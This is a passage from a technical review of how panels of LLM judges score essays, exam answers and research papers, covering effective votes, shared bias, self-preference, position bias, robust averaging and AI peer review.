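The 95.0% somewhat overstates the panel's performance. The panel was checking labels from another program, and whenever it agreed with a label, Scarinci and colleagues accepted that label without expert review. In a random sample of 400 such cases, the expert overturned 3%. The study also gives some support for varying the model instead of the prompt. Three models with one prompt each reached 91.8%, compared with 89.9% for one model with three prompts.

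Whether a panel beats its best member depends on how much the judges' errors overlap and how much better that member is than the others. When judges give scores and the panel averages them, 2.18 effective votes reduce the standard deviation of the error to 1/√2.18, or 68%, of a typical member's. To match that, the best judge's standard deviation would have to be about a third smaller than a typical member's. Averaging could therefore help more with essay scores than Kohli's votes suggest, if the judges are about equally accurate and their errors overlap no more than those of Kohli's judges.

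### What is known about essays

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* reports the closest measurement on real essays. On 64% of the ratings of the ELLIPSE essays, which were written by English learners, none of the three LLM judges or the Jev classifier matched the human level. A perfect arbiter that had to pick one of their four answers would therefore have been right only 36% of the time. This standard is strict, because an answer one level off on the five-level scale counted as wrong.

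The median of the three LLM judges' scores was right about 17% of the time. Individually, the judges were right about 20% of the time on average, and the best of them, Gemini 3.8 Flash, was right 30% of the time. The other two were much harsher than Gemini, so the median was usually one of their scores. This is what we would expect from Condorcet's theorem when most voters are usually wrong.

Most of the overlap on these essays came from shared severity. When Jev was wrong, the LLM judges gave the same wrong level 62.6% of the time, but their general severity alone would have produced 54.0%. This 8.6-point excess is much smaller than the excess of 19 to 34 points on the study's six sets of dialogues and answers. Human-scored essays can be used to correct the judges' severity, so a corrected panel might contain more independent opinions than the 64% suggests. The study did not calculate an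 effective number of votes.

Sunkavalli's audit can't supply the missing number either, because its variance breakdown counts any error shared by all the judges as a real difference between essays.

### How to measure effective votes on essays

The correlation used to count independent opinions has to be between the judges' errors, not their scores. Two excellent judges give similar scores because both recognise good essays, and poor judges may give very different scores without adding useful opinions. *Assessing the Reliability and Validity of Large Language Models for Automated Assessment* (2025) examined university students' essays and found that the highest correlation between two models' total scores was only 0.49, but none of the models reliably agreed with the human ratings on individual criteria.

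Readers' mistakes also make the judges' errors look more alike than they are, and the effect can be large. Suppose the errors of two judges each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.3, and the reader's own error has a variance of 0.5. Comparing both judges with this one reader gives a correlation of:

(0.3 + 0.5) / (1 + 0.5) = 0.53

The apparent ceiling on effective votes falls from 3.3 to 1.9. The résumé figure of 0.65 may be too high for this reason, but Kohli's figures are much less affected because each correct answer came from 100 people.

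Two independent readers per essay are enough to remove this effect. Let A and B be the two judges' scores and R₁ and R₂ the two readers' scores, and compare each judge with a different reader:

shared error of A and B = cov(A − R₁, B − R₂)

The readers' mistakes now cancel out, as long as they are unrelated to each other and to the judges' mistakes. The same calculation with A in both places gives the variance of A's own error, and likewise for B. The correlation is then:

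r = cov(A − R₁, B − R₂) / √[cov(A − R₁, A − R₂) × cov(B − R₁, B − R₂)]

The effective-votes formula uses the average of r over all pairs of judges. Any bias the readers share, such as a preference for long essays, will still count as quality.

Failed outputs should be removed before the judges' scores are compared. *RoPoLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) describes a scoring program that recorded a zero whenever it couldn't read a judge's reply. The smallest of the paper's 13 judges gave unreadable replies to 33% of one set of multilingual prompts. If two judges failed on the same long essays, their zeros would look like a shared opinion.

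An exam board would also need enough essays, from more than one assignment. Kohli's estimates stabilized after about 200 to 300 items, but essay scores may need more. The ASAP essays that Sunkavalli used each have scores from two trained raters and 11 LLM judges already, so a first estimate would require no new grading.

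## Do panels reduce bias compared with a single judge?

A panel can have many effective votes and still be badly biased. Most LLM judges are biased in the same direction when they grade essays, so averaging their scores removes little of the bias.

### The bias of an average

Let b₁ be the first judge's bias, meaning the average difference between its scores and the correct ones, and so on up to b_k for a panel of k judges. Then:

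bias of the panel's average = (b₁ + b₂ + … + b_k) / k

Opposite biases cancel, and a bias that all the judges share stays the same size however many judges the panel has. This holds whether or not the judges' errors are correlated.

It also follows that a panel's bias can't be larger than the average of its members' biases, ignoring signs. But it can easily be larger than the bias of its least biased member.

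In Sunkavalli's audit, for example, the 12 judges' average scores on the Brazilian essays differed from the human scores by +30, −23, −40, −55, −56, −63, −101, −127, −137, −147, −148 and −189 points out of 1,000. The table covers every panel that a school could form from these judges.

| Judges on the panel | Average size of the bias | Least biased panel | Most biased panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93 | −23 | −189 |
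| 2 | 88 | +3.5 | −168.5 |
| 3 | 88 | −11 | −161 |
| 12 | 88 | −88 | −88 |

A panel of three is only 5% less biased on average than a single judge, because just one of the 12 judges is lenient, and only slightly. Every possible panel of three is too harsh. Six of the 12 judges are less biased on their own than the full panel.

A panel makes the bias more predictable. The standard deviation of severity is 61 points across single judges and 32 across panels of three. A school that picks its judges blindly is therefore less likely to get a severity near −189, but also less likely to get one near zero. Removing the remaining 88 points requires a comparison with human scores.

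The same rule applies to a preference for a feature of the text, such as length. If three judges' scores change by 0.4, 0.2 and −0.1 points for every extra 100 words, their average rises by about 0.17 points.

A majority vote can make a shared bias worse. Suppose three judges each pick the more polished of two equally good essays 80% of the time, independently of one another. The majority then picks it 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = about 90% of the time. This is the effect behind Condorcet's jury theorem, applied to bias instead of accuracy.

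### Where the claim that panels reduce bias comes from

The claim that panels reduce bias goes back to *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) by Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues. They compared GPT-4, then a leading judge, with a panel of three small models from different companies (Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5) on six datasets of factual questions and chatbot conversations. The panel combined its verdicts by voting or averaging, depending on the task. It agreed with people more closely than GPT-4 did, cost less than a seventh as much, and favoured its own members' answers less than single judges did.

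The self-preference result matches the rule's prediction. If each judge gives its own family's answers an extra 0.6 points and scores all other answers fairly, each of the three families gets an extra 0.2 points from the panel. Comparisons among the three are then fair, but an answer from a fourth company's model is still at a 0.2-point disadvantage. Using different families works here because each judge favours something different, so it would not help with a preference that all three companies' models share. The study also did not test essays.

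### Sentences that judges misrate in both directions

Averaging worked much better in an experiment on short sentences. Vaugrante and Hagendorff had ten models rate about 500 sentences for sentiment and about 500 others for toxicity, on scales they converted to 1–7. Between 10 and 15 people had rated each sentence. Each model was run with three levels of prompt detail and four rating scales, which gave 120 judges for each task.

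The researchers then formed groups of three and compared the size of each group's average bias with that of a single judge.

| How the three judges differ | Reduction in bias, sentiment | Reduction in bias, toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Different models, with prompts and scales free to vary | 37.0% | 34.6% |
| Different models, same prompt and scale | 27.9% | 18.6% |

Averaging scores can't increase the average size of the bias, so the size of the reduction is more informative than the fact that there was one. If the judges' biases were normally distributed around zero, a group of three would cut the average size by 1 − 1/√3, or 42%. The reduction was fairly close to that for judges grading sentences, but only 5% for judges grading essays. Some models tended to overrate sentences and others to underrate them, so their biases often cancelled.

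A single judge's biases were also small to begin with, averaging 0.07 points for sentiment and 0.16 for toxicity, or about 1% and 3% of the scale. By comparison, the shared harshness on the Brazilian essays was 9% of the scale.

Adding a second judge gave the largest improvement, and going beyond three added little. Mixing only the prompts helped less than mixing only the models. Mixing only the scales reduced bias in toxicity ratings by 25.2%, but nearly all of this came from diluting one bad scale. That scale ran from −3 to 3, and judges using it overrated toxicity by an average of 0.31 points, perhaps because they read zero as "neutral" rather than as the midpoint. Without it, mixing scales reduced bias by only 4.6%.

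The −3 to 3 scale probably also explains why using different models helped less with toxicity when they all had to use the same scale. When they all used −3 to 3, they shared the bias it caused, so averaging couldn't remove it. Dropping that scale lowered a single judge's average bias from 0.16 to 0.11. The best kind of three-judge group lowered it about as much, but needed three times as many calls.

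These figures are averages over all the sentences, so they don't show how well a group rated any one sentence. TextBlob, a simple program that scores sentiment from a word list, had a bias of 0.02, smaller than the average LLM judge's. But it was off by 1.46 points on a typical sentence, compared with 0.37 for the LLM judges.

### Self-preference depends on who is on the panel

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) studied models from four families: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. A judge from each family compared the families' answers to 194 prompts, two at a time and in both orders, giving 9,312 verdicts in total. No judge saw its own answers, so the study measured favouritism towards other models in the judge's family.

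Awuni and colleagues tested whether judges favor their own family's answers by taking one family's answers at a time and comparing the support they got from different judges. This kept differences in answer quality from being mistaken for bias. The Qwen judge preferred Qwen's answers to other families' answers by 16 percentage points, but Qwen's answers were the best in the study, and the other judges preferred them too.

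| Family that wrote the answers | Support from its own family's judge | Average support from the other three | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 points |
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 points |
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 points |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 points |

Judges from all four model families favoured their own family's answers, by 6.7 points on average. The obvious test would have missed this bias for Yi, whose answers were the weakest, and doubled the estimate for Qwen.

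In a panel with one judge from each of the four families, the extra support for any family comes from only one judge, so it shrinks to about 1.7 points. Leaving a family out or including one twice can change the result. A panel with one judge from the same family as one of the two answers gave a different outcome from the balanced panel on 18.5% of pairs. Dropping one family changed 2.2% to 13.4% of outcomes, depending on the family.

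Favouritism can't account for all of the 18.5%. The order of the answers also affected the judges' verdicts, and was the main reason a panel of only Gemma judges differed from the balanced panel on 58.3% of pairs. The 18.5% also doesn't show which panel was right, because it comes from comparing one panel with another rather than with people. When two human annotators agreed on a verdict, the judges matched it only 57% of the time, while always giving the most common verdict would have matched it 42% of the time. The judges were also models from 2024.

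One possible cause of the favouritism is familiarity. Each judge found text from its own model family easier to predict, giving the average word fragment about twice the probability it had in other families' text. Controlling for this predictability reduced the statistical link between family and support by 61%. Awuni and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove familiarity is the cause. If it is, a panel will dilute the preference only to the extent that its judges differ in which writing they find predictable. Judges that all expect the same smooth, conventional prose could all favour it, including when a student writes it.

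### Length and style

*Judging the Judges* by Sadman Kabir Soumik (not the essay-scoring study of the same name) compares ways to reduce bias in five LLM judges: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. Most of these methods used one model at a time. Soumik also ran a panel of models from different companies, but the paper doesn't report the panel's results, so it contains no direct evidence on whether a panel reduces these biases. However, the single-judge results can be used to calculate what averaging would achieve.

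Soumik tested for length bias by showing the judges pairs of answers with the same content, one short and one padded. The score is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one, so 0 means no preference. It was +0.44 for Llama, +0.40 for Gemini Pro, +0.24 for Gemini Flash, −0.04 for GPT-4o and −0.12 for Claude. The scores average +0.18, or 0.25 if their signs are ignored. A panel that averaged these verdicts would therefore be about a quarter less biased than its judges are on average.

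An earlier version of the paper reported that all five judges preferred the shorter answer. In 16 of the 50 pairs, the "expanded" answer was actually the shorter one, so the revised version identifies the longer answer by its actual length. A school that picks two judges for their supposedly opposite biases relies on the direction of each bias having been measured correctly.

For style, Soumik gave the judges the same content as plain prose and with headings, bullet points and bold type. The effect of averaging depends heavily on the topic:

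| Topic | Range of the five judges' biases towards formatting | Average size of one judge's bias | Bias after averaging all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | +0.40 to +1.00 | 0.76 | +0.76 |
| Mathematics and reasoning | +0.25 to +1.00 | 0.71 | +0.71 |
| Coding | −0.15 to +0.90 | 0.63 | +0.57 |
| Following instructions | +0.35 to +0.80 | 0.56 | +0.56 |
| Creative writing | −0.45 to +0.40 | 0.24 | +0.06 |

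For factual questions and mathematics, all five judges preferred formatting, so averaging their scores does not remove the bias. For creative writing, their biases nearly cancel when averaged. The exact values are uncertain because each judge's score for a topic comes from only 20 comparisons. Still, the same five models could clearly be a good panel for one kind of text and a useless one for another.

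Some of the preference for formatting may be reasonable, since headings can make a technical answer easier to read. Two people who compared 30 of the pairs chose the formatted version 57% of the time, while four of the five judges chose it almost every time. The two people's choices are a weak standard, though, because one of them was Soumik and they agreed with each other on only 53% of the pairs.

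School essays rarely have bullet points, but polished language probably influences judges in a similar way. The earlier finding that a Llama judge and a Qwen judge both marked essays down for informal or non-native phrasing is therefore more worrying for essay grading than any formatting bias. Averaging the two judges' scores would leave students who write this way about as badly off as a single judge would.

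### Position bias needs no second judge

A single judge can offset its position bias by reading each pair of texts in both orders. Adding a second model that favors the same position would only repeat the bias.

How often a judge changes its verdict when the order changes also helps diagnose the problem. Suppose a judge really does prefer one answer, picks it with probability p each time, and ignores the order. The chance that its two verdicts contradict each other is:

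2p(1 − p) ≤ 0.5

A reversal rate above 50% therefore can't come from this kind of randomness. In the study by Awuni and colleagues, Gemma reversed itself on 78.8% of pairs. A judge that ignores content and picks the first answer with probability q will reverse itself with probability q² + (1 − q)². Gemma's rate corresponds to a q of about 0.88.

This correction also discards any real preference the judge had when the two orders give opposite verdicts, because the pair then counts as a tie. For the four judges together, the two orders gave opposite verdicts on 55.4% of pairs.

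Newer models may have less position bias to correct. When Soumik showed the five judges two identical answers, none favoured either position by more than 0.04. But a judge can call identical answers a tie, so this test may miss a bias that appears when the answers differ slightly.

Soumik's most successful remedy was to have one judge read each pair in both orders, with a rubric and an instruction to reason step by step. On MT-Bench, this raised agreement with people by 11.5 percentage points for Claude, 7.5 for Gemini Flash and 4.5 for Llama, with no clear gain for GPT-4o or Gemini Pro. It takes two calls per pair, as many as a two-judge panel that reads each pair once, so the two methods can be compared fairly. For essays graded one at a time, the nearest equivalent is to reverse the order of the score options in the rubric.

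### Medians and robust averages

One absurd score can shift a plain average a lot. If two judges give an essay 8 and a third gives it 0 because the program couldn't read its reply, the average is 5.3 and the median is 8. The median works as long as fewer than half the judges have failed.

Acharya and colleagues extend this idea to judges that score several traits. Their method, RoPoLL, uses the geometric median, which is the set of scores with the smallest total distance from the judges' scores. Suppose three judges score an essay's argument and grammar as (6, 6), (7, 5) and (0, 10). The averages are 4.3 for argument and 7 for grammar, while the geometric median is (6, 6). The geometric median is the same as the ordinary median when each judge gives one score. It can't help with two judges, because there is no way to tell which of them failed.

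In Acharya and colleagues' model, judge i usually gives scores that are correct on average, but with probability αᵢ it fails and gives scores that average mᵢ. If the correct score is y and the panel has N judges:

bias of the plain average = [α₁(m₁ − y) + … + α_N(m_N − y)] / N

When a panel averages its judges' scores, a single failing judge can bias the result by any amount, whatever the size of the panel, but only by giving scores outside the grading scale, such as 5,000 out of 10. A simple check would reject these. If every score must lie between 0 and 10, one judge in a panel of three can move the average by at most 3.3 points.

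To test the method, they had 13 open-weight models score chatbot answers, then deliberately corrupted some of the scores. On HelpSteer 2, which scores traits from 0 to 4, they replaced 30% of the scores from one panel of three small models with random extremes. The plain average had a typical error of about 1.45 points, compared with 1.18 for the geometric median. When the corrupted scores fell outside the scale, another panel's plain average was off by thousands of points and its geometric median by about nine.

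Without corruption, the geometric median was slightly worse than the plain average, typically by about 1% and at most by 6.4%. Natural failures, such as unreadable replies, affected 0.6% of scores on HelpSteer 2 and 3.4% on another dataset. The geometric median therefore protects against broken judges with little loss in performance, although rejecting unreadable replies and asking again would prevent many of the same errors.

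A robust method such as taking the median offers little protection against shared bias, because it assumes that judges that aren't faulty are right on average. The median of the 12 essay judges' biases is −82, only slightly better than the mean of −88. Like averaging the closest two scores, a robust method can discard the score of the one judge that detected a misread source.

### Weighting judges by reliability

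Another approach gives better judges more influence without needing human scores to identify them. Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, start from the Bradley–Terry model, which turns comparisons between pairs into a ranking. If texts i and j have qualities qᵢ and qⱼ, the model gives the probability that a judge prefers i as:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(qᵢ − qⱼ))

BT-σ, a version of the Bradley–Terry model, divides the difference in quality between two texts by a number σ for each judge. If the texts are one unit apart, a judge with a σ of 0.5 prefers the better one with a probability of 0.88, and a judge with a σ of 2 does so with a probability of 0.62. The method estimates the qualities and every judge's σ together, choosing the values that best fit all the judges' probabilities. A judge whose preferences are strong and agree with the common ranking gets a low σ and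 more weight.

Eight small models compared news summaries and conversational replies. The table gives the rank correlation with human scores, averaged over four qualities such as coherence.

| Method | News summaries | Conversation replies |
|---|---|---|
| Average the judges' probabilities | 0.452 | 0.546 |
| Bradley–Terry with equal weights | 0.494 | 0.585 |
| BT-σ | 0.505 | 0.598 |

Most of the improvement over plain averaging came from fitting a single ranking, and the reliability weights added only 0.011 and 0.013. On the summaries, the weighted panel barely beat its best member, Gemma 2 9B, which reached 0.504 alone. But the method identified the better judges fairly well, with a correlation of 0.72 on the summaries between a judge's weight and its agreement with people.

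BT-σ weights judges mainly by their consistency. The weights had a correlation of 0.90 with how rarely a judge contradicted itself by preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. A judge that ranked every essay by length would never contradict itself this way. If most of the panel also favoured length, BT-σ could give that judge a high weight and make the bias worse. Qian and colleagues warn that better agreement doesn't mean shared biases are gone.

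For a class of essays, BT-σ also has the usual drawbacks of comparing texts in pairs.

### Modelling the bias that judges share

The remaining approach treats a shared bias as something to estimate and remove. A confounder is a feature, such as length or polish, that affects several judges' scores without being part of the quality they should measure. *CARE* (2026), by Zhao, Shin and colleagues, proposes a way of combining LLM judges that takes confounders into account. A simple model shows what any such method has to assume. For judge j and essay i:

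score = aⱼ + λⱼqᵢ + γⱼzᵢ + random error

Here aⱼ is the judge's severity, qᵢ is the essay's quality and zᵢ is the confounder. The coefficients λⱼ and γⱼ measure how strongly the judge responds to quality and to the confounder, respectively. Averaging over many judges shrinks the random error but not the average γ, so the confounder still raises the panel's score.

A school can adjust for a confounder that is easy to measure, such as length, by comparing the panel's scores with human ones. But on ASAP 2.0, people rewarded length more than the models did, so this adjustment would make the panel reward length more.

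A hidden confounder is harder, because judges that share a prejudice agree with one another just as judges that recognise quality do. Suppose every judge responds to polish half as strongly as to quality, so that γⱼ = 0.5λⱼ. The model becomes:

score = aⱼ + λⱼ(qᵢ + 0.5zᵢ) + random error

The scores then look the same as if the judges were measuring a single quality, qᵢ + 0.5zᵢ, so no amount of data from these judges can separate qᵢ from zᵢ.

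The effect of polish on scores can be separated out when judges respond to it to different degrees. If one judge rewards polish and another ignores it, the gap between their scores will grow with polish, even if nobody has measured polish directly. Judges with different priors can therefore be useful even if their biases don't cancel. The scores can't show which judge is right, since polish might be part of what the exam is meant to reward, and they can't reveal severity that all the judges share.

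## How well do panels grade essays and research papers?

Few studies have tested a full panel, with a threshold and an arbiter, on long written work. *ReviewerToo* used a single model for all its personas, as did *MAGIC* for its trait specialists and Roundtable Essay Scoring for its evaluators. Most other studies compare LLM judges one at a time or replace one human rater with an LLM. These studies are still relevant to panels because they measure how much LLM judges agree with each other and with people on long texts.

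### Can an LLM replace one human rater?

In *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles*, Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues (2026) replaced individual human raters with LLMs. The texts were 631 German answers of up to about 300 words, which university students wrote after searching the web for evidence on a question in economics or medicine. Two to five trained people had scored each answer. The eight tasks had 103 criteria in total, including an overall score for each task. Most were yes-or-no questions, such as whether the answer reached a clear conclusion or named the most likely diagnosis.

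Fifteen open-weight models scored the answers using various prompts. For each criterion, the researchers calculated Krippendorff's alpha for the human raters, replaced one rater's scores with a model's, and calculated it again. On 91 of the 103 criteria, at least one combination of model and prompt could replace at least one rater without lowering alpha.

The word "ensembles" in the study's title refers to picking whichever model worked best on each criterion. The study didn't pool the verdicts of several models, so its result doesn't show how well a vote or an average would do.

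The figure of 91 also depends on choosing the best combination afterwards. The researchers tried about 200 swaps per criterion on average, and only 14.6% of all swaps kept alpha from falling. Someone who makes just 20 independent attempts, each with a 14.6% chance of success, will almost certainly succeed at least once:

1 − (1 − 0.146)²⁰ = 0.96

The real attempts weren't independent, because many shared a model or a similar prompt. Even so, a school that must choose its model and prompt in advance should expect to do worse. The best choice also varied with the subject. Prompts that included a transcript of the raters' training did well in economics, while prompts that asked about one criterion at a time did well in medicine. Baumartz and colleagues describe their results as best cases.

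The human raters' agreement was also a low standard for comparison on many criteria, since it reached a level that researchers consider even tentatively acceptable on only 37 of the 103. On one economics task, their alpha for whether the answer reached a clear conclusion was 0.035, barely better than chance. Replacing a rater who often disagrees with the others can raise alpha even if that rater was the one who was right.

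### The Alternative Annotator Test

Baumartz and colleagues also used the Alternative Annotator Test, or alt-test. It checks whether an LLM agrees with a group of raters about as well as one of the group's own members does. With three raters, A, B and C, it works like this:

1. Set A aside. For each answer, check whether A's score or the LLM's score is closer to the scores from B and C. A tie counts for both.
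2. Calculate the share of answers on which the LLM was at least as close as A, and the share on which A was at least as close as the LLM.
3. Test whether the LLM's share is higher than A's share minus an allowance, ε, by more than chance could explain.
4. Repeat with B set aside, then C. The LLM passes if it succeeds against at least half of the raters, which here means two of the three.

The allowance reflects the lower cost of using an LLM. Baumartz and colleagues set it at 0.15, a value meant for skilled raters.

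Suppose the LLM is closer to the group on 10 answers out of 100, A is closer on 15, and they tie on 75. Ties count for both, so the LLM's share is 0.85 and A's is 0.90. With an allowance of 0.15, the LLM has to beat a threshold of 0.75, and it does so by 0.10. If the LLM were only level with the threshold, chance would produce a margin that large about 2% of the time, so the LLM succeeds. With an allowance of 0.10, the margin is only 0.05, which could easily be chance, so the LLM fails. An LLM can therefore pass the alt-test while agreeing with the group slightly less than the person it replaces does.

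On 90 of the 103 criteria, at least one combination of model and prompt passed the alt-test. This result depends less on picking the best combination, because 41.9% of all the combinations tested passed. But the alt-test, like alpha, uses the other raters as its standard, so an LLM that shares their mistakes does better than one that avoids them.

### Why replacing two raters looked easier than replacing one

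In the main part of the study, which left out some extra prompts for one task, an LLM could replace one rater on 89 criteria and two raters on 93.

This doesn't mean that the LLMs agreed better with people. Agreement in a group of three depends on all three pairs of raters, and two LLMs tend to agree with each other more than two people do. For example, two humans might agree at 0.40, an LLM and a human at 0.35, and two LLMs at 0.70.

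| Group | Average agreement of its three pairs |
|---|---|
| Three humans | 0.40 |
| Two humans and one LLM | 0.37 |
| One human and two LLMs | 0.47 |

Adding one LLM to a group of human raters lowers agreement, but adding a second raises it above that of the all-human group. An exam board that used overall agreement to decide how many human raters it needs could end up replacing nearly all of them with LLMs. Comparing each LLM only with human raters avoids this problem.

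### Three LLM judges and three bar examiners

*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* compared agreement within a panel of three examiners and a panel of three LLM judges (Claude 4.6 Opus, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro). Both panels scored the same 15 Thai bar-exam answers from 0 to 10, and all six graders had the question, the official grading rules and a model answer. Alpha, a measure of agreement, was 0.77 for the LLMs and 0.36 for the examiners. With so few answers, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.76. The study didn't test a combined grade.

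The difference came almost entirely from one of the three questions. On the ten answers to the other two questions, both panels had an alpha of 0.75. On the remaining question, three candidates reached the right conclusions without naming the decisive section of law. One examiner gave these answers 1, 1 and 2, while the other two examiners gave them between 6 and 8.

The most disputed of these is the answer described earlier, which the examiners scored 1, 7 and 8. They considered its reasoning either unusable or good, while all three LLMs called it acceptable. The LLMs' scores of 5.5, 6 and 5.5 average 5.7, close to the examiners' average of 5.3. Comparing only the averages would suggest that the LLM panel graded this answer accurately, although no examiner gave it a score near 5.

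A rule that triggered a review when the LLMs' scores spanned more than two points would have flagged just one of the 15 answers with published scores. The examiners had given that answer 6, 6 and 7. The rule would have missed all five answers on which the examiners' own scores spanned more than two points.

Adding more LLMs would probably not have brought the strict examiner's view into the panel. Of the 26 models the study tested, 22 gave the three disputed answers an average of 5 or more. Only GPT-5.4 Nano, with an average of 2.3, came close to the strict examiner, and it gave one of the three answers 5.5. A school that chose its judges by their agreement with the average examiner would tend to reject any judge that took the strict view. Three examiners are too few, though, to tell how common that view is among Thai examiners.

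Part of the LLMs' agreement came from the materials they shared. Their alpha fell from 0.77 to 0.57 without the grading rules, and to 0.47 without the model answer. A panel grading open-ended essays, which have no model answer, might therefore agree less than this one did. Claude 4.6 Opus was also one of the five candidates whose answers were graded, so it graded three of its own answers.

Some of the other judges would have been hard to use on any panel. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, gave every one of the 15 answers either 3.5 or 7.5. If it were paired with a judge that uses the whole scale, their scores would differ on middling answers because Haiku never gives a 5 or a 6.

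### Finding the rare bad text

Companies that develop language models also use LLM judges to find the occasional poor text among many good ones. *LLM-as-a-Judge Failures at Automating the Identification of Poor Quality Outputs* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested panels on this task, using long texts written by language models. The panels did better than a single model, and models did better overall than crowdworkers, though the task was hard for both. But panels of cheaper models agreed less with developers' careful judgements than panels of leading models did.

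The result differs from that for factual question answering, where Verga and colleagues found that a panel of three small models agreed with people more closely than GPT-4 did. One likely reason is that judges of free-form writing have no reference answer, and weaker models may often miss faults without one.

Voting can then make matters worse. Suppose 5% of texts are bad, and a cheap judge passes every good text but catches only 40% of the bad ones. It is right on 97% of all texts, which sounds excellent. But if three such judges make independent errors, the share of bad texts that a majority catches is:

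0.4³ + 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 = 35%

Condorcet's condition, that each judge is right more than half the time, therefore has to hold on the bad texts themselves, which high overall accuracy doesn't guarantee. Sending a text to review when any one of the three cheap judges flags it would catch 78% of the bad texts. A school that wants to find failing essays should test each judge on failing essays, and may do better by reviewing every essay that at least one judge flags than by using a majority vote.

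### Three AI reviewers of the same paper

The most detailed evidence on research papers concerns written criticisms rather than scores. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) compared individual AI reviewers with the human reviewers of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. They didn't combine the AI reviewers' verdicts, but they calculated how much the criticisms from three of them would cover together.

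Each AI reviewer could read the paper, its supplementary files and any code, and raise up to five criticisms. Forty-five scientists then spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms by humans and AI. They judged whether each criticism was correct, significant and supported by enough evidence.

| Reviewer | Criticisms that were correct | Criticisms that met all three standards |
|---|---|---|
| Best human reviewer of each paper | 92.3% | 48.2% |
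| Worst human reviewer of each paper | 79.1% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |

The AI reviewers made more mistakes than the best human reviewer, but a larger share of their criticisms met all three standards. The limit of five criticisms probably helped the AI reviewers, because human reviewers made almost nine each and often included minor points.

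The AI reviewers also repeated one another. When Kim and colleagues paired each criticism from one AI reviewer with each criticism from another, about 21% of the pairs made the same point, compared with about 3% for two human reviewers. GPT-5.4 judged whether each pair matched, and the researchers corrected the figures for its error rate on pairs that people had labelled.

Comparing 21% with 3% overstates how much more AI reviewers overlapped than humans did, because each rate depends on how many criticisms each reviewer makes. If two reviewers share two points and make four criticisms each, 2 of their 16 pairs match, or 12.5%. If they make nine criticisms each and still share two points, only 2 of 81 pairs match, or 2.5%. Multiplying each rate by the average number of criticisms per review adjusts for this. A typical criticism by an AI reviewer then had about 0.9 matches in another AI's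 review, while a typical human criticism had about 0.3 in another human's, so AI reviewers overlapped about three times as much as humans did, rather than seven times.

This overlap limits what a panel adds. One AI reviewer raised 27% of a human reviewer's points, about the same as the 26% that another human raised. Three AI reviewers together raised 46%. If each had covered 27% independently, the three would have reached:

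1 − (1 − 0.27)³ = 61%

By this measure, three AI reviewers covered as much as two independent ones would have. Some of the shortfall may be because some human criticisms are hard for anyone to think of, which would limit a human panel too. The first AI reviewer seems to be the most useful addition to a human panel, especially since 26% of the AI criticisms matched no human criticism and most of those were correct.

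The scientists' comments also reveal faults that a second AI reviewer might not catch. The most common complaint was that AI reviewers didn't know what was normal in a field. In one case, GPT-5.2 criticised a particle physics paper for including too little detail for outsiders to reproduce the analysis. A specialist replied that physicists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, keep such details within the collaboration. An arbiter without this knowledge would probably agree with GPT-5.2.

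Other mistakes are easier to correct. Claude Opus 4.5 complained that a paper on air pollution had ignored a known bias in climate models, but the paper described a correction for it over several lines. An arbiter could settle that by searching the paper. So it helps to separate AI reviewers' claims about what a text contains from their claims about what a field expects, and to send the second kind to a specialist.

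### Can LLM scores pick out the best papers?

*How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez, 2026) compared single judges from three companies on 300 papers submitted to the ICLR 2026 conference. A third of the papers had earned a talk, a third only a poster, and the rest had been rejected. The researchers matched the groups by topic. The table gives the median scores, on a scale from 0 to 10.

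| Reviewer | Rejected | Poster | Talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| Human reviewers | 4 | 5.33 | 6.5 |

All three models gave accepted papers higher scores than rejected ones, but none separated talks from posters. The models' medians average 6.7 for both talks and posters, which happens to be close to the human score for talks but is too high for posters.

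The models' feedback was also similar in emphasis. Requests for comparisons with competing methods were more common in all three models' feedback than in human feedback, while questions about how much computing power a method needed were more common from humans. Using models from three companies didn't bring attention to computing power up to the human level.

The published test statistics fit a sample of 100 accepted and 50 rejected papers, half the stated size. If that was the sample, a randomly chosen accepted paper outscored a randomly chosen rejected one 79% of the time on GPT-5.4's scores, 75% on Claude's, 69% on Gemini's and 92% on the average human score, counting each tie as half a win.

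*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in a much larger comparison, covering all 75,800 reviews of papers under review at the same conference. Detection software had labelled 21% of the reviews as AI-generated. Among the 8,015 papers with both kinds of review, an accepted paper had a higher average human score than a rejected one 82% of the time, and a higher average AI score 71% of the time.

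In both comparisons, as in *ReviewerToo*, the human scores had helped determine the decisions. In the larger comparison, the human average also usually drew on more reviews than the AI average, which made it less noisy. The gap therefore doesn't measure how much better humans were at recognising good research.

### Similar reviews, and scores that authors can raise

Baumann and colleagues argue that conferences shouldn't use today's AI systems to write reviews, partly because those reviews are too alike. They converted each review into a list of numbers representing its wording and meaning, then measured how similar the lists were, with 1 meaning that two reviews are essentially the same.

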